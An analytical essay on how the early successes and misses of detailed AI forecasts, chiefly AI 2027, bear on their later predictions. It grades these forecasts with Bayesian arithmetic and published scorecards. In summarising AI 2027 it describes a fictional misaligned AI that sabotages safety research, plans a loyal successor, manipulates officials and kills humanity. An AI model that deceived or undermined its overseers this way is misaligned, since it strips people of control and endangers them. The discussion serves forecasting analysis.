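# Should a detailed AI scenario be believed more when its early predictions come true?

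## What a detailed AI scenario claims and how evidence bears on it

An AI scenario describes how artificial intelligence might develop, in a sequence of dated or ordered steps. It usually begins with modest developments a few months away and ends with enormous ones, such as AI systems that do AI research without people or that escape human control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a widely read example, published in April 2025 and told largely month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI.

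By December 2026, the dates on the first five chapters of *AI 2027* have passed or nearly passed, and some of the events they predict have happened. People disagree about what this implies for the remaining chapters, in which AI takes over its own improvement and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone. This section calls claims whose dates have passed "early steps" and claims whose dates lie ahead "later steps". Whether the success of early steps should make anyone believe the later steps more depends on what sort of claim a scenario makes, and on some simple facts about probability that are easy to get wrong.

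### The steps of AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 companies begin to advertise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, as personal assistants. The agents impress in selected demonstrations but do real work badly, though programmers already find the specialised ones very useful. Side notes include numerical forecasts, such as a score of 65% for mid-2025 agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks. In late 2025 OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacenters and trains its models mainly to be good at AI research. By early 2026 those models handle much routine coding, and OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without them. Later that year China's government pools the country's AI research around one company, and the job market for junior programmers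 falls into turmoil.

In the scenario, AI progress speeds up in 2027. A model called Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in January, and in February Chinese spies steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In March comes a "superhuman coder", which the authors define as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. An AI that does the same for all AI research arrives five months later, and one vastly better at research than any human arrives three months after that. Superintelligence, which beats the best human at every cognitive task, follows within another month. Forecasters call this period the takeoff, when AI that does AI research makes AI progress much faster.

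Agent-4, OpenBrain's model in September 2027, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers wrote down for it. Training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, nobody could tell whether it was honest or only appeared to be. It sabotages some of OpenBrain's safety research and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of the misalignment, an insider leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using the model.

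The scenario has two endings, which depend on this vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on. Agent-4's successor becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in mid-2030 the resulting joint AI kills nearly all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 against carrying on. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and rebuild from models whose written reasoning people can follow, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028 under the control of a small group of executives and officials. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point.

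### How the authors wrote it and how sure they were

Kokotajlo had used the method before, in a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in this way to 2026. He argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future. He also expected the actual world to diverge quickly from his account. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* the same way, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time to an ending, after which they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments through an imagined crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

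The team applied this procedure less strictly than it sounds. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, co-author Eli Lifland explained that always choosing the most likely event would produce a story with too few surprises. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. So the team included specific surprises that it knew were improbable. One was the goals of the story's misaligned AI. Lifland recalled giving them a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because any exact guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. On the large matters (the timing, whether the AI is misaligned, and how far governments get involved), the team tried to depict what it thought most likely.

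In an appendix to the chapters on 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues also described the forecast up to that point as "substantially more grounded" than what follows. For 2025 and 2026 they could extrapolate existing trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. From 2027 the story has AI speeding up AI research, which changes those trends, and they thought the passage from research engineer to superintelligence might go up to five times slower or faster than they depicted. A second appendix, attached to the events of October 2027, compares the task with predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 of the story, before everything that makes the scenario alarming, because this is the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction", according to its *About Us* page.

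The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance, were later. A median can be later than the mode when there is a long tail of later dates, because the most likely year may still hold only a modest share of the total probability. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time of publication. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it engaging, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers take it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the courses he considered possible would be slower.

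Many readers wrongly thought the AI Futures Project had been confident about 2027. In January 2026 it published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists newspaper articles that implied this. The foreword of *AI 2027* contributed to the misunderstanding, because it introduces the story as the authors' "best guess" and had no note on modes and medians until November 2025.

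### Scenarios and probabilistic forecasts

A probabilistic forecast states the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. "There is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2028" is a probabilistic forecast if artificial general intelligence is defined. A scenario narrates events without giving their probabilities. When the story says that OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder in March 2027, a reader cannot tell from that sentence whether the authors thought the event was 60% likely or 6%.

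*AI 2027* combines a story with numerical forecasts, which complicates how evidence bears on it. The forecasts appear in a side panel of figures and in several research supplements that include probability distributions, and they shaped the story to different degrees. Lifland told AXRP that the team carried its estimates of computing power more or less directly into the story. The forecasts of timing and takeoff came later and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, because shifting the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. That is partly why the story kept a date that no longer matched its lead author's forecast.

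A forecaster can also revise a forecast, while a published story stays as it is. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates slightly closer again. Lifland and Kokotajlo have also graded the story itself, beginning in February 2026 with its predictions for 2025. These grades show how the story's early steps fared, but people still need a rule for using them to decide what probability to give the later steps.

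### How a true early step changes the probabilities

The rule uses three terms. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, a flight may have a 10% chance of leaving late in general but a 60% chance if it snows. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over a rival, which here means a different account of the future that also makes predictions about the early period. The ratio is the probability of the observation if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

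Suppose a reader gives 20% credence to the view that AI will soon accelerate its own development and 80% to the rival view that it will remain a useful but ordinary technology. Then some early step happens. If that step had a probability of 0.8 under the first view and 0.4 under the rival, the likelihood ratio is 2. The reader's odds on the first view double from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the credence from 20% to 33%. If the step also had a probability of 0.8 under the rival view, the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 20%, even if the prediction looked impressive.

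For a story made of several steps there is also the chain rule. The probability that the whole story comes true equals the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The factors match the way Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, since they wrote each period assuming that the earlier ones had occurred. Because the factors are multiplied, a long story is improbable even when each step is likely. Ten steps that each have a probability of 0.8, given the steps before, have a joint probability of about 0.11. Adding a detail cannot raise the probability, although people often feel that it does, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A story as detailed as *AI 2027* has almost no chance of coming true in every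 detail, and nobody involved expected it to. When Kokotajlo announced it on a web forum, he hoped it would "rhyme with reality". The useful probability is therefore that of a less detailed story that includes the main events.

If the first five of those ten steps come true, the probability of the whole scenario triples, from 0.11 to 0.33. This calculation uses no new information about the remaining five steps. Their probability is still what the authors originally assigned them on the assumption that the first five would happen.

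In a simple two-step scenario, early step A has a probability of 0.5, and later step B has a probability of 0.1 if A happens. The probability of the whole scenario, A and then B, starts at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. When A happens, the first factor becomes 1, so the scenario's probability doubles to 0.10. Whether B itself has become more probable is a separate question, which depends on the probability of B if A does not happen.

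Suppose an early step A has probability 0.5, and a later step B has probability 0.1 if A happens. If B's probability without A is also 0.1, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of B. If B's probability without A is only 0.02, its overall probability before the news was 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06, and the news raises it to 0.1. If B is more likely without A, say 0.2, its overall probability started at 0.15, and the news lowers it to 0.1.

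| Probability of B without A | B before the news | B after A happens | Whole story, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05, then 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05, then 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05, then 0.10 |

The last column is the same in every row. The probability of the whole story doubles whether the probability of its later step, B, rises, stays the same or falls. This doubling happens only because less of the story is left to go wrong, so it does not show that the rest of the story has gained support. A supports B only if A was more likely in a world heading for B than in one that was not. This holds in the first row, where A had a probability of 0.83 if B was on its way and 0.48 if it was not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. In the second row both probabilities are 0.5, so the ratio is 1.

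By the same arithmetic, a failed early prediction refutes the scenario as written but does not by itself refute its ending. If A is false, the probability of the full scenario drops to zero, but the probability of B falls only to what it is without A, and in the second row it does not fall at all.

Some of the links in *AI 2027* do resemble the first row, according to its authors. Kokotajlo and colleagues said that if the superhuman coder arrived later than March 2027, they would also expect a slower takeoff, because the difficulty of the first stretch is evidence about the difficulty of the next. A coder that arrived on time would therefore be evidence for a fast takeoff. They made a similar point about Agent-3 and Agent-4, which in the story reason in long strings of numbers that humans cannot read. If the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people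 will notice misalignment much more easily, and the authors said their story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

Other links look closer to the second row. Companies that expected large profits from ordinary AI products would also have built giant datacenters in 2025, so the construction of those datacenters is weak evidence about whether a system will turn against its makers two years later. A scenario follows a single path, so its authors can at best convey how probable B is once A has happened. Readers have to learn how probable B would have been without A from the authors' separate models or from people who hold a rival view.

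## The record of What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

Most of *AI 2027* is about dates still in the future, but two earlier works have longer records. *What 2026 looks like*, a story Kokotajlo published in August 2021, describes a period that is now almost over. *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, is an essay that extends trends and argues for each extension.

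### What Kokotajlo predicted in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote his story more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed. In the story, companies turn such models into chatbots in 2022. By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. Training runs then stop growing, and in 2024 developers have models write notes to themselves while they work, though the models often end up producing gibberish. Developers also link many model calls together in what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". In 2025 such a system plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. In 2026 the same technique produces AI assistants that do useful paid work.

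Much of the story is about politics. Russia uses language models to produce cheap propaganda, American campaigns train them to shift voters' opinions, and online platforms use them to censor posts and nudge users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

The story stops there because Kokotajlo found the next part difficult to write. In a note he added after ChatGPT came out, he explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he had put the earlier years online first. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take twenty years or more had found the published part reasonable without noticing how close its events would bring the world to a takeover. People can therefore grade only his claims about the steps before the takeover.

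### The grading of 2022 to 2024

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025), by a user of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, grades the scenario's first three years. It covers 35 claims, which are all the statements in those chapters that the grader thought could reasonably count as meaningful predictions. Some are precise, such as that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 50 trillion trillion operations. Others are vague, such as "The hype is building."

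The grader gave each claim a score for correctness and another for difficulty, using a rubric from a study of science fiction writers' predictions. Correctness is 0 for a claim that is plainly wrong, 1 for an ambiguous claim or near miss, and 2 for one that is plainly right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

- 1: people generally knew it already
- 2: experts agreed on it
- 3: it was speculative but followed a trend
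- 4: it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed
- 5: there was no trend to go on

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Claims graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column adds up the yearly figures because the post's own totals for partly correct and wrong claims (8 and 6) contain an arithmetic error. Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of the graded claims, with the share falling from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. Scott Alexander judged the predictions more favorably in *Introducing AI 2027*, writing that "He got it all right" before listing a few exceptions.

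The grader reported an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, although the table implies 1.34. The grader also multiplied each claim's correctness by its difficulty to get a "smartness" score out of 10, which averaged 3.37. Dividing 3.37 by 1.43 gives the average difficulty of Kokotajlo's claims, weighted by correctness. The result is about 2.4, which is between expert consensus and speculation along a trend. Every claim that the grader marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

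Predictions that most experts would also have made have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so most of the evidence comes from the harder claims, and Kokotajlo's record on those was mixed. The grader was most impressed by his predictions that revenue would quickly repay training costs, that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run would be about the size he gave.

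The scores are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who had not checked them all carefully. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the grading was not fully independent of Kokotajlo's circle. To score difficulty, the grader also had to judge in 2025 what had seemed obvious in 2021. The grader thought the claim that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran out of new users was among the furthest off, but a commenter considered it "completely on the money".

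As an experiment, the grader also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, score the claims for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale, partly because it had no web access. But a second human grader could probably change the average noticeably too.

There is also no obvious benchmark for judging 19 out of 35. Kokotajlo anticipated this problem in 2021, when he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed but more accurate story that they had written that year.

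### Kokotajlo's own verdicts

Nobody seems to have graded the chapters on 2025 and 2026 claim by claim. The fullest assessment is *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk*. Together with the earlier grading, it shows fairly clearly what he got right and wrong.

| Claim in the story | Date in the story | Outcome |
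|---|---|---|
| Chatbots spread amid enormous hype | 2022–2023 | Right |
| Revenue repays training costs in about a year | 2023 | Right |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but the controls came in late 2022 |
| Models reason by writing notes to themselves | 2024 | Right |
| Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
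| AI assistants become useful for real work | 2026 | Right |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI propaganda and censorship transform public debate | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong, but hard to measure |
| Training on games such as Diplomacy leads to useful agents | 2025–2026 | Wrong |
| The internet divides into ideological territories | 2026 | Wrong |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he made his correct predictions by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write out its reasoning to reach a better answer, and several such systems can call on and check one another. Researchers now call the written reasoning "chain of thought", and the groups of systems, which he called bureaucracies, resemble the frameworks that run today's AI agents. He thought he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

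Collier pointed out a less famous correct prediction. In the 2025 chapter, safety researchers set up situations in which an AI can apparently gain by treachery. The results are confusing, and they shock no one because other setups produce the opposite behaviour. She said this had happened often in 2025.

Collier and Kokotajlo disagreed about what the error on chip factories meant. Collier noted that companies had planned many new factories, but nearly all were late and the shortage had worsened. She suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo accepted the mistake but not the generalisation. He had also predicted that self-driving cars would not arrive soon, and he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. One wrong claim about factories can't settle the disagreement, but Collier's point matters for any scenario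 whose later steps need a lot of construction.

On propaganda, Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed this". He then became less sure, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results, and thought the effect could be negligible or as large as he had feared. His prediction of a divided internet failed more clearly. In 2021 he had expected technology companies to keep using moderation to favour the left, and the right to build its own platforms in response. Instead, many companies stepped back from politics or changed sides, and Elon Musk bought Twitter without driving away everyone on the left. The technology to divide the internet this way existed, but people did not use it as he expected. The LessWrong grader had likewise found his technical claims more accurate than his social ones.

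Kokotajlo's mistake about games is the most instructive for judging later steps. He expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s by training the models on games. He predicted a breakthrough in Diplomacy in 2025, followed by general assistants. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, but it didn't lead to general assistants. Developers got those by training models on mathematics, coding and web research problems. Kokotajlo called his version "totally wrong", although he was right that developers would combine language models with trial-and-error training in some way.

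The assistants arrived when Kokotajlo predicted, but not in the way he described, so they are weaker evidence for the rest of his account. An early step supports a later one when the same cause produces both, and he had the general cause right but the particular one wrong. He thinks his record should increase people's trust in *AI 2027* to some degree.

### How reviewers graded Situational Awareness

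Aschenbrenner's essay is easier to check piece by piece, because he gave the trend behind each prediction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) describes his method as counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power used for training roughly triples each year, which is half an order of magnitude, and better algorithms add another half, so training becomes ten times more effective each year. Further gains come from "unhobbling", changes that let a model better use abilities it already has. From this he argued that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2027.

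In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he worked out what these trends would require. By about 2026 the largest training cluster would contain the equivalent of a million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote, and draw a gigawatt of power. Annual investment in AI would be about $500 billion, and would reach $2 trillion by 2028. He described the figures as rough calculations.

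The broadest scorecard is *How did Leopold do* (Harris, 2026). In March 2026 Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compare the main claims of *Situational Awareness* with evidence from the web, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. Harris considered a numerical review from June 2025 more careful than this scorecard. In June 2026 a forum user called Edison announced a third scorecard in a comment on Harris's post.

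| Prediction | June 2025 review | Harris, March 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and infrastructure | Mostly on trend | Ahead | On track |
| AI capabilities | Not graded | Benchmarks met, but no "shocking leap" | On track |
| Revenue | Early target met, then too slow | Behind | Not graded |
| Open models fall behind | Not graded | Wrong | Wrong |
| A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not graded | Behind, date not reached | Open |
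| AGI by 2027 | Not graded | Unresolved | Open |

The grades differ mainly because the reviewers looked at different things at different times. The 2025 review measured inputs. Four large technology companies planned about $320 billion of capital spending, compared with the $300 billion that Aschenbrenner's trend implied for that year. The largest confirmed clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while the trend implied about 300,000. Growth in these inputs, which are the early steps of his argument, supports his claim that companies would keep spending, but the step from more computing power to AI that does research on its own needs separate evidence.

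Another difficulty is that a forecaster can do well on specific predictions while the claim that connects them remains in doubt. One commenter on Harris's post objected that the scorecard had neglected the essay's central political claim, an arms race between the United States and China, and saw no sign of such a race. Harris added a section on China, which credited Aschenbrenner with most of his specific predictions, including Chinese espionage and the production of fairly advanced chips. Another commenter agreed that Chinese companies had become much more competitive, but saw little evidence of a large state-backed push to build ever bigger models. China's government had even discouraged imports of Nvidia chips.

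### The revenue prediction

Aschenbrenner "very naively" estimated that a big technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in mid-2026. OpenAI's run rate had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He assumed that a company would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and that revenue would keep doubling every six months.

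In March 2026 Harris put the best figure at $60 billion and called the revenue prediction the clearest miss. A commenter replied that being within a factor of two, months before the deadline, was not so bad, and Harris softened the wording.

No AI developer had reached the target by the middle of the year. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's revenue rate at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. Their combined rate passed $100 billion, but Aschenbrenner had written about a single company. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

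Anthropic has since come closer. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) put its run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October. The Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026) reported that this was $10 billion more than a month earlier. Actual sales are consistent with these rates. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gave third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year. If Anthropic kept adding $10 billion a month, it would reach $100 billion around the end of December, about half a year late.

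Aschenbrenner's revenue growth trend was more accurate than his date for reaching $100 billion. Starting from $2 billion in February 2024, doubling every six months gives $64 billion in August 2026, a little over $80 billion at the end of October, and $100 billion only in December. The October figure almost exactly matches Anthropic's. This comparison is generous because it starts with OpenAI and switches to whichever company later took the lead. OpenAI's revenue fell well below the trend. Still, a reader who used the trend to estimate the leading AI company's growth would have come very close, even though the forecast missed if its date and type of company are taken literally.

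### The prediction about open models

Anyone can download the weights of an open model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wrote that open models were fairly good in 2024 because AI companies had published their methods until a couple of years before. Since the leading companies now kept their advances secret, he expected "far more divergence" between the best proprietary models and open ones, with a few American companies far ahead of everyone else.

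This has not happened. In June 2026 Edison estimated that the best models from DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier. At the end of the year the best open models are still Chinese and some months behind the strongest public ones. In a reply that Harris posted, Claude said this was probably the essay's most consequential error, because much of Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy depends on the idea that secrets would give the United States a lasting lead.

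However, he had said that American companies would pull ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and in the same chapter he predicted that they would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. If they did, he should have expected a small gap. Together, the two predictions allow for a wide or a narrow gap, so the size of the gap alone is weak evidence about his judgement.

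How the Chinese companies kept up matters more. Claude mentioned in its reply a January 2026 conviction for stealing Google's chip secrets, which fits Aschenbrenner's warnings about espionage. But it also credited DeepSeek with real innovations in model design, and noted that Chinese companies had collected millions of conversations with Claude. Companies can train a rival model on such conversations, a technique called distillation. Neither innovation nor distillation requires stolen secrets. To the extent that these explain the narrow gap, Aschenbrenner overestimated how much protection secrecy would give.

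## The record of AI 2027 to the end of 2026

*AI 2027* has a shorter record than Kokotajlo's first story, but it is easier to grade because he and his co-authors attached numbers to many of its claims. The most detailed assessment of its first chapters is their own, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that, on the measures with numbers, AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed in the story, and they judged most of the other claims to be on schedule. The 65% depends on what is counted, and other reasonable choices give figures from below 60% to above 80%.

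### How the authors arrived at 65%

The authors graded each numerical prediction with a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a valuation of $500 billion comes in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took about six months instead of about two, so the multiplier is roughly a third.

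Test scores are more awkward to convert. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark on which models fix real bugs in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, which is 69% of the predicted gain in more than twice the time. The prediction therefore looks much worse to a grader who checks it on the date in the story than to one who waits a few months.

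To combine the 15 predictions into one number, the authors grouped them into categories, summarised each category, and averaged the categories. Different versions of this average gave 58% to 66%. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew about as fast as predicted. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five categories, that one contains all seven compute predictions, and that these score 1 while the other eight predictions score 0.55. The average of the categories is then 0.64, and the average of the predictions is 0.76.

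The AI Futures Project preferred the category average because it is mainly unsure what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and it can track capabilities directly. That preference seems right for a scenario about what AI can do. The category average also gave the less flattering result, so it seems unlikely that the project chose it to make the scenario look better.

### Which predictions ran fast and which ran slow

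| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 | Well behind |
| Coding time horizon | Two different curves | Slightly faster than the model's central curve, much slower than the published graph | 1.04 or 0.66 |
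| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Already substantial in early 2025 | Reached that level only in late 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two grades because a graph the authors published in April 2025 contained an error. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete with a given success rate. The graph showed how this length would grow for coding tasks at an 80% success rate, but its curve rose faster than the authors' forecasting model implied. Actual time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model's central curve for a superhuman coder in March 2027, a comparison that better tests the authors' reasoning. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, a comparison that better tests the forecast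 as published.

The research speed-up, which forecasters call uplift, did worst, at about 17% of the predicted level. *AI 2027* had overestimated the starting level. After it came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for late 2025 roughly matched its original one for the start of the year, so the forecast was about a year out. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggested that the grade was arguably too harsh, since AI's contribution had grown a good deal during 2025. That objection is partly right if the question is how fast the speed-up is growing, but the story's later chapters depend on its level as well as its growth.

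The authors' best guess was that no company had carried out a training run that used substantially more computing power than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They could not rule one out because companies disclose so little about training.

### The claims without numbers

The authors also commented on almost every sentence of the text for 2025 and found much of it accurate. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. Agents for programmers did far better, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The authors thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than expected.

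Several of the successes were easy. The chapter on late 2025 explains that developers train models to predict text, then to follow instructions, and then to obey a written specification. This was already true when AI 2027 came out, as the authors acknowledged. Anyone describing the period would have got it right, whatever they thought about superintelligence, so this description has a likelihood ratio of 1. Because it takes up a good part of the chapter, a reader who counts accurate sentences will overrate the forecast.

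AI 2027 most clearly erred by overstating the leading company's advantage. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February 2026 the authors estimated that the leading American companies were within two months of each other. One reader thought even this estimate was too simple, because different companies led in different areas, and asked which one the authors had in mind. The error could matter later in the story, because a company with a lead of weeks has less time to stop and examine a suspicious model than one with a lead of many months.

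Other claims were too vague to settle. AI 2027 said that by late 2025 developers would update models so often that it would make little sense to speak of a model's training as finished. Its authors counted this as correct, but the same reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining and would have given it a B or B minus. AI 2027 also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots abused users without encouragement. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some of its behaviour but not all, and the authors left open whether the prediction had failed.

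### How late is a month?

An earlier assessment was much more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, judged the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated". By its account, everything predicted for August had essentially happened by the end of September, about a month late.

A commenter pointed out that *AI 2027* came out in April, so its August predictions were for only about four months ahead. A one-month delay therefore meant that four months of predicted progress took five, a pace multiplier of 0.8, even though a month is short in a story that runs for years. Someone replied that the arithmetic was right but that 25% more time was not "significantly behind", since it would move the story's dramatic events only from January 2027 to about June. They were also unsure whether delays would stay proportional, because a late research assistant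 would delay whatever it was supposed to help build.

The delay can be correctly described in months or as a multiplier of the predicted speed, but only the multiplier can be compared across periods. If events move at 80% of the predicted speed, they are one month behind the forecast after five months and six months behind after thirty. The authors' figure of 65% is lower mostly because it includes measures that the check-in's verdict did not depend on, such as valuations and the research speed-up.

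### The second grading

In the summer of 2026, the authors raised their estimate to about 75%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they are averaged.

The authors had also changed the list of predictions, so the new figure doesn't by itself show that AI had sped up. They removed old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025. Removing a prediction that missed badly, such as the SWE-bench score, tends to raise the average, while removing compute predictions that were on schedule tends to lower it. They also began grading the research speed-up separately for public models and for those that companies use internally.

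AI 2027's largest error was now its forecast of public attention to AI, which it had tied to a survey. The survey showed no increase, although the authors thought AI was clearly more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. A different measure may have been better, but forecasters who replace one after an unfavorable result lose much of the benefit of having given a number.

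They were more pleased with the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", which they called "very on-point". They thought the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss.

### The predictions for 2026

The authors have not yet graded the whole of 2026, but evidence from late in the year covers most of its main claims.

| Claim for 2026 | Evidence by late 2026 | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|
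| Leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue | $81 billion | Ahead |
| Leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion | Behind |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast | Perhaps 2 to 3 times at Anthropic | Probably ahead |
| Time horizon of about three working weeks | Depends heavily on the kind of task | Unclear |
| China pools its AI research around one company | No sign of it | Wrong so far |
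| Best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months | Right |
| Leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders | Probably not | Behind |

Anthropic's run rate had already passed the predicted figure by the end of July and was almost 50% above it by the end of October. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The authors had used OpenAI for their 2025 grade, and OpenAI was still below the predicted figure in August. Switching to Anthropic seems fair because OpenBrain stands for whichever company is in the lead.

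Valuation remained well behind the scenario. Anthropic planned to list its shares on November 19 at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Duprey, *Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO Is Nov. 19*, 2026), and Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* derived lower values from the prospectus. Even the $2 trillion Anthropic hoped for in October (Euronews, *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid*, 2026) would have fallen short of the scenario. Investors in the story pay about $45 for each dollar of the leading company's annual revenue, while at $1.4 trillion they would pay about $17 for each dollar of Anthropic's.

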